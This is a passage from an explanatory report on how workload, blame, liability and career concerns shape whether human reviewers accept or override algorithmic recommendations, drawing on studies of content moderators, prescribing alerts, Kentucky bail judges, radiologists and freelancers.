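Some managers and researchers in Blackwell's workshops also criticised "average handle time", the mean duration of a decision, because it encourages moderators to put speed before quality. Jan Smole, who had managed trust and safety processes at TikTok, said that moderators under high productivity pressure "game the system" and make mistakes as a result.

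### The companies' replies and the missing measurements

The companies have mostly answered such accounts with general statements about staff welfare. In 2022, TikTok and its contractor Teleperformance did not respond to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's detailed lists of allegations, but both said they were committed to their employees' wellbeing. Teleperformance and another outsourcing firm, PartnerHero, gave a similar answer to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025). A third firm, Telus, said it had "a comprehensive well-being framework" and offered unlimited wellness breaks.

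In its Portuguese-language statement *Íntegra do posicionamento* (2024), TikTok said it had more than 40,000 people working in trust and safety and expected to spend over $2 billion on that work that year. It also said that a recent restructuring had improved its quality assurance. All these replies predate the two 2026 accounts.

A right to breaks does not remove the pressure on workers if their employer counts the time against them. One of the TikTok moderators Gebrekidan interviewed said that wellness sessions and even trips to the toilet lowered a score for how much of the shift people spent working, so nobody could risk attending the sessions.

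Most of this evidence is testimony, and some of it comes from people in a dispute with the companies. A branch of the Communication Workers Union supported Gebrekidan's research while TikTok workers in London were seeking union recognition. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* is a campaign document that calls for an end to unrealistic quotas and to any productivity target for the most disturbing material. Blackwell acknowledges that her workshops, held in June and July 2022, included few workers in the most precarious jobs. The Indian study is the strongest source because a researcher watched the work, but it covers only 16 people.

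None of these works measures how many errors a quota causes. Chatterjee and her co-authors write that there is little data on whether working conditions affect moderators' decisions, and their own study shows how a target can lead to an error but not how often. A platform could find out by randomly assigning moderators different targets and comparing their verdicts on test items with known answers, mixed into the queue unannounced.

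### Clinical alerts, where rejection is quick

In many hospitals, software checks each prescription against rules about allergies, doses, kidney function and drug interactions, and warns the doctor when a prescription breaks one. Many of these systems use fixed rules rather than machine learning, but the doctor, like the moderator, must decide whether to act on a machine's output.

With clinical alerts, however, rejecting the output is usually quicker. A doctor who follows a warning may have to find another drug, recalculate a dose or order a test, while overriding it often takes only a click. She may have no quota or agreement score, but the patients in the waiting room give her a reason to hurry.

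Override rates are high but vary widely. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average rates from 46% to 96%. More recent figures fall at both ends of that range and beyond it.

| Alerts | Number | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| All medication alerts in a set of Canadian hospital records, 2023 | 850,672 | 98% |
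| Very severe drug interactions, one teaching hospital, 2019–2021 | 38,409 | 88% |
| High blood pressure in patients with kidney disease | 1,243 | 60% |
| Painkillers unsuited to the patient's genes, 2020–2024 | 2,361 | 37% |

The Canadian figures come from *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026). Pharmacists saw more of the Canadian alerts than any other group did. The teaching hospital's figures come from *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Doctors postponed another 15% of the blood pressure alerts, described in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), until the patient's next visit.

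Several sources connect overrides with workload, though none isolates its effect. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), hospital staff named time pressure and information overload among the causes of alert fatigue, the loss of attention that follows too many warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) cites research by Ancker and colleagues in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert as the number per patient visit rose. Another review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), cites a study of UK hospital nurses in which those who received more than 20 alerts a shift had higher override rates and reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than ten. But the study compared different nurses at a single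 point in time and relied partly on self-reports. Nurses with more alerts may also have had more irrelevant ones.

Workload alone cannot explain why clinicians override the painkiller alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) reports that emergency staff, who are usually busy, overrode only three of 75 alerts, while family and internal medicine doctors overrode 52%. The patient's history made a larger difference. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken a drug of this kind before, and about 4% when the patient had not. They may have reasoned that the patient had already tolerated the drug. The difference could also reflect the effort of following the alert, since it is easier to choose a different painkiller for a new patient than to persuade someone to give up a familiar one.

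### Why time pressure favours the cheapest action

The evidence from content moderation and prescribing fits the explanation that people short of time tend to take whichever action requires the least effort. In moderation that is often to approve the machine's output, and in prescribing it is usually to reject it. A general change in how much hurried people trust machines would not explain both patterns, because more trust would lead doctors to accept more warnings and less trust would lead moderators to ignore more flags.

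This comparison cannot prove the point by itself, because doctors have more authority and training than moderators, and the two kinds of software may differ in how often they are wrong. Comparisons within one job are better evidence, and the best available comes from an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions that the hospital's software flagged in 2024. The software had three levels of warning, which differed in what a doctor had to do to keep the prescription.

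| What the doctor had to do to keep the prescription | Flagged prescriptions | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Write down a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Could not keep it without revising it | 3,427 | 97% |

The result in the last row is nearly automatic, since the software would not issue an unrevised prescription. The jump from 1% to 54% is more informative, because doctors could still issue the prescription unchanged if they wrote a reason. But having to write a reason cannot explain the whole difference. The hospital did not assign the levels at random, and if it reserved the higher level for more serious problems, doctors had a better reason to heed those warnings. The kind of problem certainly mattered. Doctors dropped 68% of the prescriptions with a questionable dose or frequency, but fewer than 2% of those with a questionable indication, meaning that the drug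 did not suit the diagnosis.

A pharmacist sometimes reviewed the doctor's reason, and the easiest response was to do nothing, because the system issued the prescription if the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds. Pharmacists let the time run out in 295 of 1,384 cases (21%) and approved 80% of the other 1,089. Some of the missed deadlines may have been deliberate, because a pharmacist who agreed with the doctor did not need to answer. But the record looks the same if the pharmacist was on the phone, so a prescription issued after a missed deadline is not evidence that anyone checked the reason.

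Redesigning the form can thus change which action takes the least effort within the same job. The moderator who skipped posts that needed four steps might have de-ranked them if de-ranking had taken two. The Shanghai doctors might have ignored far more warnings if they had not had to give reasons. An organisation whose reviewers approve or reject nearly everything should check how long each verdict takes before concluding that they trust the AI too much or too little.

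### Whether the alerts deserved to be dismissed

One objection is that doctors dismiss alerts because most are useless, and there is good evidence for this. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* (2022) checked 382 alerts against patients' medical records and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The researchers chose alerts that doctors often overrode, so the share is probably higher for alerts in general. At the teaching hospital with 38,409 very severe warnings, one combination of blood-thinning drugs produced half of them. Pharmacists who reviewed the overrides there recommended a change in only 3.2%.

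Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. The range was 63% to 100% for allergy alerts, 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts, and 14% to 57% for alerts about drugs unsuitable for older people. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden interaction alerts from primary care practices in the United States, in a system whose designers had tried to exclude unimportant warnings. It found 68% of the overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks including heart damage and dangerously low blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, so it may not represent their colleagues.

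A high override rate is therefore weak evidence of a conflict of interest. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) says it is also weak evidence of inattention, since an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision. Even a doctor who cares only about her patients might ignore a type of warning that is nearly always irrelevant, because the time she saves goes to other patients. If she dismisses it because she knows its record, she is responding to the quality of the output rather than vetoing it reflexively.

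But the objection does not show that doctors check the alerts they dismiss. In a survey for *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025), 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. Like the claims doctor who signs her whole queue unread, a physician who dismisses every alert will usually be right but will miss every one that matters. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that false alarms can also make dismissal a habit, so that clinicians overlook warnings that could prevent harm. In Poly and colleagues' review, all five studies that examined harm found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

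It is less clear how much harm better attention would prevent. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of research up to the end of 2024, found only eight suitable studies and described the alerts' effect on patients as unproven.

Making alerts harder to dismiss would not necessarily help, because it also discourages correct dismissals. Suppose that 7 of every 100 alerts are relevant, and that having to write a reason for each dismissal leads doctors to give way to 54% of alerts, as in Shanghai, whether or not they are relevant. For every 100 alerts, the doctors would fix about four faulty prescriptions and change about 50 sound ones. Real doctors would presumably distinguish relevant alerts from irrelevant ones to some extent, but Tang and colleagues counted a prescription as "irrational" whenever it broke one of the software's rules,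 so their figures cannot show how well.

Removing useless alerts avoids this problem. The hospital in the physician survey stopped showing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month and found no significant change in what its doctors prescribed.

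## Blame and legal liability among judges and radiologists

Judges and radiologists sign their decisions, and a judge can lose an election, or a radiologist a lawsuit, over one bad mistake. Avoiding blame is therefore an important secondary interest for both, and a machine's recommendation affects how much blame each mistake would bring. Content moderators are less exposed to blame because outsiders rarely trace any of their hundreds of daily decisions to them.

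Suppose a judge releases a defendant who then commits a serious crime. If an algorithm had recommended release, she can say she followed official advice, and some of the blame passes to the people who designed or adopted the algorithm. If it had recommended detention, her critics can point out that she ignored a warning, and she bears all the blame. The recommendation therefore changes the penalties for her mistakes in the override formula, even though the release and the crime are the same.

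### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

In Kentucky, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant must pay bail to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man who could not pay bail of $7,500 in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail. McKay also points out that only a lenient judge's mistakes are visible, because everyone can see when a released defendant commits a crime or misses a court date, but nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have done either.

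In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions that Kentucky judges made between March 2011 and June 2013. Throughout that time, the state used the same 12-question checklist to predict rearrests and missed court dates. For example, a defendant scored seven points for a new charge while another case was pending and two for an earlier misdemeanour conviction. A court officer added up the points and told the judge by phone whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). The judge was not given the exact score and decided within a few minutes.

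On 8 June 2011, a new state law began recommending "lenient bail", meaning release without payment, for all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but it made no recommendation for high-risk ones. Judges could still require payment if they gave a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk".

The law did not change how the officers calculated risk. The recommendation followed automatically from the risk level, so a judge who had already heard that a defendant was a moderate risk learned nothing more about him from it. If recommendations influence judges only by conveying predictions, the law should therefore have had no effect. If they also reduce the blame judges face when a release goes wrong, lenient bail should have become more common, but only for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants.

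Albright's model shows how less blame could change a judge's decision. Suppose that half of the defendants who must pay bail stay in jail, and that the judge receives 20 units of blame for each detention and 100 for each lenient decision followed by misconduct. (These numbers are invented.) Requiring payment then brings her an expected 10 units of blame, so she requires it whenever she thinks the chance of misconduct is above 10%. If the recommendation halves the blame for misconduct to 50, her threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk now gets lenient bail, although her estimate of his risk has not changed.

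The results fit the blame model. Lenient bail became about 15 percentage points more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, up from 31%, with no similar increase for high-risk defendants.

Albright also compared defendants just above and just below each cut-off, who had almost the same score but different risk levels. The table shows how much more often judges gave lenient bail to those just below.

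| Cut-off | What differs just below it | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high | Risk level and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate | Risk level only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The 6.5-point gap in the first row existed before there were any recommendations. It reflects the risk level itself and the fact that fewer of the defendants just below the cut-off had felony convictions. The law added another 6.2 points, an increase of about 40% relative to the 16% of defendants just above the cut-off who received lenient bail.

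But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points could come from judges who had not been using it before. The second row covers the lower cut-off, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. Before the law, the gap there was already 80% as large as it was afterwards, so Albright infers that judges had been using the risk levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30–40%.

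As a further check, Albright looked at defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and scored zero on the checklist. Judges don't need an algorithm to see that these defendants are low-risk, but the rate of lenient bail also rose in this group, by about 15 percentage points from 66%.

### Whether blame explains the Kentucky result

The study is strong evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding any new prediction. The evidence that blame explains the change is weaker, because Albright did not measure blame. Some judges may have thought that an elected legislature was entitled to set bail policy. Having to give a reason may have discouraged others from departing from the recommendation, as it seems to have done with doctors in Shanghai, although a two-word reason takes little effort. The recommendation may also have informed judges in a way the model leaves out. "Moderate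 risk" is a vague label, and a judge might have concluded from the law that people with access to the data considered such defendants safe to release. That would not explain much of the increase among defendants who were already obviously low-risk.

Albright supports the blame explanation with anecdotes. Judges in New York City have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a defendant committed a lethal crime after receiving low bail. The district attorney faced calls for removal over the bail, partly because it was inconsistent with the defendant's risk assessment.

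In the March 2024 version, Albright (2024) also reported that judges responded less to the recommendations in areas with more Black defendants, which widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with the same score. Albright suggested that the recommendations protected judges less from political blame in those areas. This is possible, but judges in those areas could have differed from other judges in many other ways, and the 2025 version omits the result.

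The 30–40% increase was from a base of 16%, so it amounts to about five or six more lenient decisions per 100 defendants. Judges still required payment in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, similarly concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

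Shifting the blame was not necessarily bad for justice in Kentucky. If judges hear only about the releases that go wrong, they have an incentive to be harsher than the public would want, and the recommendation may have offset that incentive. McLaughlin and Spiess proved that penalising departures from a recommendation never helps, but their proof assumes that the decision-maker otherwise shares the public's aims. However, even a bad recommendation can shield judges from blame. Kentucky's legislature chose the cut-off of 14 points as a matter of policy, and a much lower or higher one would have given judges the same excuse.

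### Judges before an election

A recommendation to detain makes leniency riskier for the judge, especially when voters are paying attention. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

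The sample covered 38,953 hearings between November 2016 and July 2019. Of the 55 judges, 17 were up for re-election in 2017, and Angelova and colleagues used the other 38 for comparison. The two groups saw similar defendants. In both, defendants averaged about ten prior arrests, and the algorithm recommended detaining 20% of them. Over the whole period, judges released about two thirds of the people it recommended detaining, so they could have become much more cautious by detaining more of them.

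The timing is informative because a judge's stake in avoiding a scandal changes over those few months, while her skill is unlikely to improve and then revert. But the study cannot show how much the recommendation contributed, because a candidate who wants to look tough on crime might detain more high-risk defendants even without an algorithm's assessment.

Following the algorithm more often might also have improved the decisions, since Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Yet rates of pretrial misconduct changed little around the election, even though more people went to jail. Perhaps most of the additional people jailed would not have committed misconduct, or perhaps the detentions prevented some misconduct but involved too few defendants to affect the overall rate.

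### How mock jurors judge radiologists

Radiologists, who interpret medical scans, face blame mainly through malpractice lawsuits. In the United States, juries decide the cases that reach trial. In a 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues investigated how AI affects a jury's view of the radiologist. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, the researchers recruited ordinary people because they serve on juries.

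The 1,334 participants each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the required standard of care. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the case, which differed only in what they said about AI. The percentages come from a radiology news site's report, AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

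| What the jurors read about AI | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its findings are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

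The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but jurors were much harsher if the AI had found what the radiologist missed. In the brain bleed case, 72.9% then sided with the patient, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI. Agreeing with the AI gave the radiologist little protection. When the AI also missed the bleed, 50.0% still sided with the patient, and the difference from the 56.3% without AI could easily be chance (p = 0.33).

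Telling jurors the AI's error rates helped the radiologist in both situations, though less in the cancer case. Bernstein thinks people tend to see AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic once they know it makes mistakes. But the jurors may also have reasoned sensibly about how hard the scan was to read. If an AI that is almost always right when it clears a scan has missed a bleed, the bleed was probably hard to see. If half of the AI's findings are false alarms, ignoring one is less careless.

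Jurors who reason well can still judge a radiologist unfairly, because only patients who come to harm sue. The jury hears about the one AI alert that the radiologist wrongly dismissed, but it may never hear about the false alarms that the same radiologist was right to dismiss.

The same team then tested whether it matters how the radiologist uses the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The researchers gave 282 people the brain bleed case, in which the AI correctly flagged the scan but the radiologist missed the bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the alert. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and again after the alert.

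*AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a report in the managed care journal AJMC, states that 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist read it twice. It also states that the lower figure was close to the result with no AI. The second reading therefore removed most or all of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI, although the patient was no better off.

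### Doctors as judges of other doctors

Doctors, too, can think worse of a colleague who rejects an AI's advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) surveyed 2,000 American adults about a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, so the physicians' opinions are a better guide to German verdicts than the public's.

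The patient in this experiment had ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows the Americans' average ratings.

| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended that dose | The AI had recommended the other dose |
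|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The rating was about 0.4 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whichever dose that was. Among the German physicians, the AI's support made a clear difference only for the non-standard dose. All three groups rated the doctor lowest, on average, for giving that dose against the AI's advice. Among the German public, however, this rating was not meaningfully lower than the one for the same dose with the AI's support.

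Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. This is less reassuring if the doctor is supposed to check the AI. They also conclude that doctors have a strong incentive to follow AI advice that matches standard care, and this incentive is just as strong when standard care is wrong for the patient.

All these experiments used short written cases, which leave out most of what happens in a trial. Participants heard no lawyers or opposing expert witnesses, and they answered alone instead of deliberating. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of real verdicts. The differences between versions are more trustworthy because the researchers assigned the versions at random, but a good defence lawyer might reduce them. Most lawsuits against radiologists never reach a jury, as AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*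 acknowledges. Jurors' opinions can still affect settlements, and they affect patient care if radiologists anticipate them.

### Whether real radiologists respond

The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment with practising radiologists. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and say which patients needed a follow-up scan. The first session had no AI results. In the other three, the radiologists saw results that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's, and 12 of the 90 were deliberately wrong. The researchers told the radiologists in one session that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would not be saved. They excluded from the analysis one radiologist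 who had realised the results were not from an AI.

| Radiologists' mistakes on the X-rays where the AI was wrong | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered an unnecessary scan after a false alarm | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| Missed a cancer that the AI had cleared | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

The AI's results were identical in the last two columns, so the difference between them should reflect how the radiologists felt about leaving a record of disagreement. Keeping the record raised the rate of unnecessary scans by 5.5 percentage points (p = 0.03). It also seemed to increase missed cancers, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The wrong AI results had a far larger effect. Even when the radiologists expected them not to be kept, they raised the rate of unnecessary scans by 29 points and the rate of missed cancers by 24. Most of the harm in this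 experiment therefore looks like automation bias, with a smaller contribution from fear of blame.

These proportions are very uncertain because each session included only 40 decisions on false alarms (five radiologists reading eight each), so 5.5% is about two decisions. Fear of blame may also matter more in hospitals than it did in the study, because Bernstein and colleagues could not expose their participants to real legal risk.

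Hospital records show that radiologists come to disagree with AI less often, but they don't show why. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in one American hospital system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, become too trusting, or grown more aware of legal risk. Legal risk cannot be the main influence on all of them, though, since after five years some still rejected half of the flagged clots while others accepted nearly all of them.

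### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer can also take the blame for failures that she had little power to prevent. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a misleading indicator light helped convince the operators that an open valve was closed. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which happened after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they rarely had to handle. Elish argues that blaming the operators distracts from how the whole system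 shaped what they could see and do.

This seems to contradict the Kentucky study, in which blame is supposed to move from the human to the people behind the algorithm. The results may differ because Kentucky's judges could point to a law that the legislature had passed, while a radiologist can point only to software and remains responsible for the diagnosis. About half of the mock jurors found the radiologist at fault for a brain bleed that the AI had also missed. But the jurors were not asked about the AI's developer or the hospital, so the experiment cannot show how they would have divided the blame.

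Taking the blame for errors she had little power to prevent does not by itself give a reviewer a reason to check. If a hospital allows a radiologist two minutes for a scan that needs ten, she will miss some abnormalities however hard she tries, even if she could be sued for missing them. The hospital also has less reason to give her more time if she will take the blame.

### Whether more liability would improve checking

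Even when a reviewer has enough time, greater liability can make her either more careful or more defensive. Suppose an AI flags 100 chest X-rays as possible cancers, and half of them are false alarms. Reading each X-ray carefully takes time that the radiologist values at 0.5, or 50 in total. She would then dismiss 50 of the flags, one of them wrongly, and order follow-up scans for the other 50 patients, one of them unnecessarily. Each unnecessary scan causes her inconvenience equivalent to 2, and each missed cancer adds an expected liability of L.

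| What she does | Cancers missed | Unnecessary scans | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses every flag without reading | 50 | 0 | 50L |
| Reads every X-ray carefully | 1 | 1 | 52 + L |
| Orders a scan for everyone without reading | 0 | 50 | 100 |

If L is below about 1, she does best to dismiss every flag. If L is between 1 and 48, she does best to read carefully, so some liability improves her work. But if L is above 48, even the one cancer she might miss by reading is too great a risk, so the threat of a lawsuit leads her to approve all 100 flags without careful reading and order a scan for everyone.

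Suppose that each missed cancer does 1,000 units of harm to other people and each unnecessary scan does 50. Careful reading is then better for the public than scanning everyone, because it does 1,100 units of harm in total instead of 2,500. If the radiologist bore all the harm from both mistakes herself, she would read carefully. If she bore the full 1,000 for a missed cancer but only 2 for an unnecessary scan, she would scan everyone. High liability therefore makes her defensive because it applies to only one of her two possible mistakes. This is usually the case in practice, since patients are much more likely to sue over a missed cancer than over an unnecessary scan. Judges are in the same position, because voters hear about crimes by people on release but not about detained people who would have been harmless.

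No experiment described here varied liability and measured how carefully people checked. The available evidence suggests that reviewers act defensively. Elections made judges follow recommendations to detain more often, without a clear improvement in safety. Keeping the AI's results on file made radiologists order more unnecessary scans but did not reduce the number of cancers they missed. Baird, one of the researchers behind the jury experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients suffer the anxiety and discomfort of further tests as a result.

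The jury experiments suggest two ways to reduce this pressure without removing liability. One is to tell jurors how often the AI is wrong, which in the brain bleed case brought the radiologist's risk of being found liable back to about what it would have been with no AI. The other is to judge radiologists partly by their procedure, so that one who reads each scan before and after seeing the AI's result has some protection if she makes an honest mistake. This would directly reward checking, but only if a court could tell a careful second reading from a glance, and the mock jurors had to trust that the second reading was careful.

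## Professional standing and the reflexive veto

Fear of blame usually makes a reviewer more willing to follow a machine, but concern for her professional standing can make her less willing. If an expert approves everything an AI recommends, her employer may wonder whether it needs her. If people believe that only skilled experts can improve on the AI, she can look skilled by overriding it, even when she suspects that it is right. Economists call this kind of incentive a career concern, because it comes from how a decision affects other people's opinion of the decision-maker's ability.

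### Why an override can look like skill

Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models a worker who forecasts which of two outcomes will occur, such as whether an investment will succeed or fail. An algorithm also makes a forecast, which both the worker and the manager see. The worker then submits a forecast, and the manager later learns what happened. Some workers are more accurate than the algorithm and others are less. Each worker knows which kind he is, but the manager does not, and every worker wants the manager to think he is skilled.

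In an invented example, half of the workers are able and would be right 90% of the time on their own, while the other half would be right 60% of the time. The algorithm is right 75% of the time. Without the algorithm, a worker's best way to look able is to be right, so everyone reports what they really think.

With the algorithm, the firm would like the able workers to keep reporting their own opinions and the less able ones to copy the algorithm. Forecasts would then be right 82.5% of the time on average. But if only able workers overrode the algorithm, the manager would take any override as proof of ability, even one that turned out to be wrong. A less able worker could then pass for an able one by contradicting the algorithm. Weitzner proves that this efficient arrangement can never last, because the less able workers always gain by abandoning it.

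Instead, the less able workers override the algorithm in some of their disagreements with it. The more often they do this, the less impressive an override becomes, until they gain nothing by doing it more. With the numbers above, this happens when they override in about 66% of their disagreements. The table shows the chance that a worker is able, given what the manager has seen.

| What the manager sees | If only able workers overrode | After less able workers respond |
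|---|---|---|
| Worker overrode and was right | 100% | 69% |
| Worker overrode and was wrong | 100% | 27% |
| Worker followed the algorithm, which was right | 47% | 55% |
| Worker followed the algorithm, which was wrong | 9% | 14% |

When a less able worker disagrees with the algorithm, he is right only a third of the time. Yet in the last column he can expect the manager to see a roughly 41% chance that he is able whether or not he overrides it, so deferring would not help his reputation. Average accuracy is 77.5%, compared with 75% without the algorithm, so the firm gets only a third of the possible improvement. The result is worse in Weitzner's own example, where the workers are right 55% or 62% of the time, depending on their ability, and the algorithm is right 60% of the time. The workers' final forecasts are right 58.5% of the time, so the firm would do better to use the algorithm alone.

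In the invented example, able and less able workers both override about 30% of the algorithm's forecasts, so a manager who only counts overrides learns almost nothing about who is able. The able workers are right in 75% of their overrides and the others in 33%, but the manager has to see many outcomes to notice the difference. Weitzner therefore says the model suits important, infrequent decisions. An employer who can check hundreds of a worker's verdicts will soon learn how good she is, and a few overrides made to impress will not help her much.

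A less accurate algorithm makes the problem worse, provided it is still more accurate than the less able workers. Able workers have more reason to override an algorithm that is wrong more often, so less able workers can imitate them more convincingly by overriding it too. The less able workers also lose less by contradicting it.

### When agreeing is safer

Economists studied this motive long before they applied it to AI. Gilat Levy's *Anti-Herding and Strategic Consultation* (2004) models decision-makers who care about their reputations and can ask others for advice. They contradict the advice too often, and some avoid asking for it even when it is free.

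David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein had reached the opposite conclusion in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), which explains why managers copy one another's investments. The managers in their model do not know how able they are. Able managers tend to respond to the same evidence and so to be right or wrong together, while less able managers respond to noise. If a manager copies a colleague and they fail together, people may conclude that both were able but unlucky. If he fails alone, he looks incompetent, so he has a reason to follow his colleague even if he privately disagrees.

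These predictions are compatible because they depend on different conditions. Reviewers are more likely to contradict the AI when they know how good they are and their evaluators believe that the best reviewers can beat it. They are more likely to herd with the AI when they are unsure of their own ability and their evaluators expect a good expert and a good AI to be misled by the same cases. An evaluator with that expectation will forgive a radiologist for missing a tumour that the AI also missed, but not for missing one that it found.

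An override's effect on a reviewer's reputation also depends on whether evaluators expect weak reviewers to defer. If everyone in the example above reported their own opinion, the able workers would disagree with the algorithm 30% of the time and the less able ones 45% of the time, so disagreement would be a sign of low ability. An override is impressive only if the evaluator assumes that a less able person would have deferred. That assumption becomes harder to defend as AI improves, since nobody can show superior skill by overriding a system that beats every available expert.

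The reason for the disagreement may also matter. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution and Persuasion*, distinguish between evidence a person has overlooked and evidence she has interpreted differently. A lawyer can accept an AI's correction fairly easily if it points to a clause she missed. A hiring manager who considers a gap in a candidate's employment a bad sign will find it harder to accept that the gap does not predict performance, because she would be conceding that the AI has better judgement. In their model, less skilled people ignore good advice to resemble skilled people, who rely on their own judgement. Hiding the AI's reasons can help, because a skilled person who cannot see them must consider that she may have missed something. She then follows the advice more often, which makes following it less embarrassing for everyone else. This suggests that explanations may not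 always improve oversight, though the result is theoretical and assumes that people update their beliefs rationally.

### An experiment on being seen to follow an AI

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) tested whether people follow an AI less when someone who can affect their career is watching. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, to sort blurred pictures into 16 categories such as cats, chairs and trucks. For each of 50 pictures, workers chose a category and then saw the AI's choice. If the two differed, they could keep their answer or switch to the AI's. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

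Each worker earned $10 and had a chance of a second job at double the rate. A human resources specialist would score the workers, and Almog would use the scores in deciding which 30% to rehire. For a third of the workers, chosen at random, the specialist would see only how many of their final answers were right. For the others, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist was instructed to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI.

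| | Specialist sees accuracy only | Specialist also sees switches to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all pictures | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed with them | 64% | 56% |
| Final answers that were right | 79.1% | 76.4% |

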